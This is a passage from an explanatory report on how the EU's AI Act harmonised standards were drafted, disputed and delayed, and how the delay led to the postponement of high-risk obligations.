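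The Ombudsman's finding concerns the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit. She did not rule on whether large technology companies dominate JTC 21, so the decision neither confirms nor refutes the group's report. The Commission can fairly cite the decision in support of its oversight, but the decision does not prove that the committee is balanced, since a few companies could have too much influence even in a properly supervised committee.

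### Would the new regulation change this?

On 6 October 2026, while the inquiry was still open, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. It would replace the 2012 regulation, as Adach (2026) explained in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software. The main aim is to develop standards faster, and the Commission hopes to cut the average time from six years to four.

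The proposal would also give European and national standards bodies stronger duties to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The duty on national bodies could matter most, because those bodies cast the votes and civil society is particularly weak in the national committees whose members are known. The proposal would add new transparency and accountability requirements, and free repositories for standards developed under EU law.

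The repositories would put the 2024 ruling into practice, but they would hold standards rather than the minutes and membership lists the group wanted. EUbusiness mentions no duty to publish experts' employers and no vote for the four funded stakeholder organisations. Unless the detailed transparency requirements go further, an outsider would still struggle to find out who a consultant in JTC 21 was working for.

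Some of the proposed shortcuts could make companies' influence harder to trace. The Commission wants to use more technical specifications from outside the European system and to let other standards organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised work. Companies may already have shaped those texts in bodies where European consumer groups and unions have no right to take part, as happens with SC 42. The effect would depend largely on the conditions and safeguards that the Commission has promised for outside specifications.

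The funded organisations share some of these concerns. In *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, published by CEN-CENELEC, the consumer group called for focused amendments and warned that faster procedures must not make standardisation less inclusive or transparent. It wanted the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights, and to employ a permanent team of assessors from several disciplines instead of the external consultants it often uses for other standards.

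In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, Small Business Standards and two other business associations welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of small firms. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal and could add disclosure rules or voting rights before adopting it.

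## Why are the standards late, and did company influence delay them?

JTC 21 missed both of the Commission's deadlines for the AI Act's standards. By September 2026 it had finished only one of the main standards, on quality management. A dispute over an international standard favoured by large American companies seems to have delayed that one, but it explains much less of the delay to the others.

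### Two missed deadlines

The European Commission adopted its first request on 22 May 2023 and gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to deliver standards in all ten areas. That deadline comes from the German version of the request, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023). In September 2024 the two organisations reported "significant delays". In January 2025 the Commission circulated a new text, *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), with a deadline of 31 August 2025.

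The Commission did not adopt the new request until 23 June, but the final text kept the August deadline, which left ten weeks (European Commission, 2025, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*). CEN and CENELEC had already said in April that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The new request also gave them two months to update their work programme, and their first quarterly report would have been due after their final report. The Commission probably carried the date over from the January draft without expecting anyone to meet it. JTC 21's secretariat gave the new deadline as August 2026 in slides that the Council of the EU circulated that September, but the deadline in the request is August 2025.

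In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set their own target of the fourth quarter of 2026. The secretariat's slides had named five "foundational" standards, with others on subjects such as datasets and bias to supplement them. A fact sheet on Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website, listed only one of the five as published by September 2026:

| Standard | Latest reported state |
|---|---|
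| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | In development; a draft went to the Commission in December 2025, before public enquiry |
| Trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229) | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Not published |
| Conformity assessment framework | Not published; a technical report appeared in 2024 |
| Datasets and bias | Not published; a technical report on data appeared in 2024 |

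The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, but the published ones include texts on sustainable AI and on the competence of AI ethicists, which cannot replace the missing standards.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring what they sell. SC 42 had already produced an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and some members of JTC 21 wanted to use it to meet this requirement. An anonymous expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to do so. The group also reported that a Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was JTC 21's editor for the item.

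The companies had a commercial reason to want international standards, because a multinational that follows one standard everywhere avoids the cost of a separate European system. The 2023 request also allowed CEN and CENELEC to adopt certain international standards if the results fully reflected European values.

The problem was that ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation rather than to people. Suppose a company's software for marking school exams gives the wrong grade to 200 of 20,000 pupils. The company expects five of them to complain, at a cost of €2,000 each, while fixing the software would cost €100,000. If it considers only its own risk, it can reasonably leave the fault alone. Under the Act, the harm to all 200 pupils counts, including the 195 who never complain.

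Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, raised a related objection, telling the group on the record that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. The British standards body, BSI (2026), compared the requirements and found that the international standard doesn't cover reporting serious incidents to authorities or a strategy for complying with the Act, both of which Article 17 requires. It covers data management, but through controls that a company can choose to leave out. BSI sells standards and has an interest in companies buying both standards, though the gaps it lists are easy to check against the Act.

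International AI standards also contain many recommendations and few requirements, which the anonymous expert attributed to lobbying by technology companies. Only requirements help establish a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 would have had to add them in any case.

The members eventually agreed to start a European project and go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. When the European Commission ruled against ISO/IEC 42001, it cited the management system's different purpose as well as the mismatch over risk. In its 2025 request, which was stricter than the first, the Commission said that CEN and CENELEC should not base harmonised standards on international ones unless they could ensure compatibility with the Act's purpose and approach. The argument might have been much shorter if the Commission had written this in 2023.

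Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The group gives no dates and does not say who made the estimate, and its account of the American push relies on one unnamed witness. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) also notes delays, which gives the general point some independent support, but it does not blame companies for them.

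### How EN 18286 reached the Official Journal

The European replacement, EN 18286, entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Smith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner and liaison organisations, including ETUC, ANEC and Equinet, could comment as well as the national bodies.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard applies across sectors, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. A provider that follows it still has to work out for itself how to meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality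 or accuracy.

The standard at the centre of the dispute was therefore the first to be ready. The risk management and trustworthiness standards are later still, which suggests that the dispute did not cause the whole delay. The dispute may have taken experts' time away from other drafts, particularly in Working Group 2, which handles both quality and risk management. But even EN 18286 would probably have been late without the dispute. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard more than 14 months after the original deadline, so a one-year delay from the dispute would not account for all of the lost time.

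### Other reasons for the delay

The original deadline allowed about 23 months, while European standards take six years on average. EN 18286 took a little over three years from the first request to adoption, so it missed the Commission's deadline but was still faster than average.

The drafters also spent nearly 14 of those 23 months without a final law. The 2023 request acknowledged that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, which the EU published only in July 2024. Negotiators had settled most of the text by the end of 2023, and the list of ten areas never changed, so the lack of a final law probably caused some rewriting but no serious disruption. Waiting for the final law would very likely have delayed the standards further.

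Much of the work was also new, and a committee cannot agree on a reliable test that nobody has invented. In its January 2025 draft, the Commission noted that nobody had built on product safety law before to write detailed specifications, such as test methods, for identifying and reducing risks to fundamental rights. Smith, who writes about AI standards, similarly argued that the EU had asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art.

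JTC 21's secretariat gave two further reasons in its slides: consensus takes time, and many experts who had joined were new to drafting standards. The second is a drawback of the wider participation that Corporate Europe Observatory wants. A union lawyer or discrimination researcher may improve a standard considerably but need months to learn how the committee works. That is a reason to pay for training and support for newcomers, and the secretariat asked national bodies to help them.

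In February 2025, less than three months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft. They found problems with detail, scope and fit, which suggests that the drafts were far from finished. Problems with scope are hard to fix at that stage, because moving a subject from one standard to another means changing both.

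The complaint about technical detail may be connected to company influence. Hallensleben told the group that many stakeholders preferred standards about best practice to "enforceable requirements", and a draft written to satisfy them could easily have been too vague for the Commission. But some civil society experts had their own reasons for not wanting a standards body to set limits. The Commission's summary does not show which drafts were too vague or who wanted them that way.

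Standards have also been late in fields where American technology companies have much less at stake. Smith pointed to medical devices and to a cement standard whose revision has taken more than a decade so far, which has frustrated the cement industry. For radio equipment, the EU had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment. These cases make it likely that the AI standards would have been late whoever sat on the committee.

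### Did companies delay the work on purpose?

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had delayed the standards. They reasoned that these companies prefer to work at the international level, where they have more influence, and gain if the European process stalls. A delay may also hurt them less than their smaller competitors, because a company with a large legal department can cope without a harmonised standard. Consensus rules gave the large companies a way to delay the process.

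This shows motive and opportunity, but the group produced no document or first-hand account of a company deliberately stalling a draft. The episode it describes in most detail also fits the theory of deliberate delay poorly. Some companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which already existed and would have been the quickest option if the Commission had accepted it. They seem to have wanted a standard that suited them, and the delay came because other members justifiably refused to accept it.

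Delay was also risky for companies at first. Until the EU changed the law, the high-risk obligations were due to apply in August 2026 even if the standards weren't ready, in which case companies would have had to comply without a presumption of conformity. Delay became more attractive during 2025, as talk of postponing the obligations grew. Repeated objections from the same companies to points the committee had already settled, especially from 2025 on, would be much better evidence of deliberate delay than anything now public.

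### Faster drafting with less consensus

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and agreed on what they called an exceptional package of measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see each draft for information and final comments before public enquiry.

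They also decided that CEN and CENELEC can publish a draft without a Formal Vote if national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

This could matter a great deal to groups outside the committee. Suppose a consumer organisation points out during the enquiry that a draft on bias lets each provider choose the measure of fairness that makes its product look best. The national bodies may agree that this is a weakness but approve the draft anyway, because companies need a standard soon. CEN and CENELEC would then publish the clause unchanged. If the Commission cited the standard, providers could rely on the clause until a second edition replaced it, which might take years.

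According to CMS, critics of the drafting group argued that using a smaller group and compressing the steps weakens the "core principle of consensus", and some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where the choices affect fundamental rights most directly. Choosing people who are already active favours those whose employers pay them to take part, although it could equally bring in a few committed academics.

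CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that they had consulted the four funded stakeholder organisations, and that the enquiry remained open to everyone. National bodies can still reject a draft at the enquiry stage, and the Commission can still refuse to cite it. These powers help guard against a bad standard but are much less useful for improving a mediocre one.

### How the delay changed the law

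In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Kroet (2025) that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were not ready. It could have written common specifications or issued guidance. On 19 November 2025 it published the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Commission, 2025), which proposed postponing the obligations. In February 2026 it was still considering guidance.

Under that proposal, the high-risk obligations would have taken effect some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 in case it never did. This would have given any company that wanted more time a direct reason to slow the standards down. Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by making the final dates the fixed start dates.

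The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July, nine days before the first obligations were due. Obligations for uses such as hiring and education moved 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. Those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) cites both the late standards and delays in setting up national enforcement as reasons, so the original dates might have slipped even if the standards had been on time.

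Large technology companies were among those who asked for more time. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called for a pause in June 2025. A week later, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the postponement, though from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

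Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and that campaigners were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement a year later. Their concern is understandable, because someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original Act promised. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) objected for the opposite reason. She considers the high-risk rules excessive, and wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels had only given itself more time.

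That time may not be enough. EN 18286 took about 50 weeks from the start of its public enquiry to citation. If a draft enters enquiry in early December 2026 and takes as long, the Commission would cite it about two weeks before the obligations begin in December 2027, leaving companies almost no time to apply it. Skipping the Formal Vote could save some time. The Commission's 2025 request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if the remaining standards take longer.
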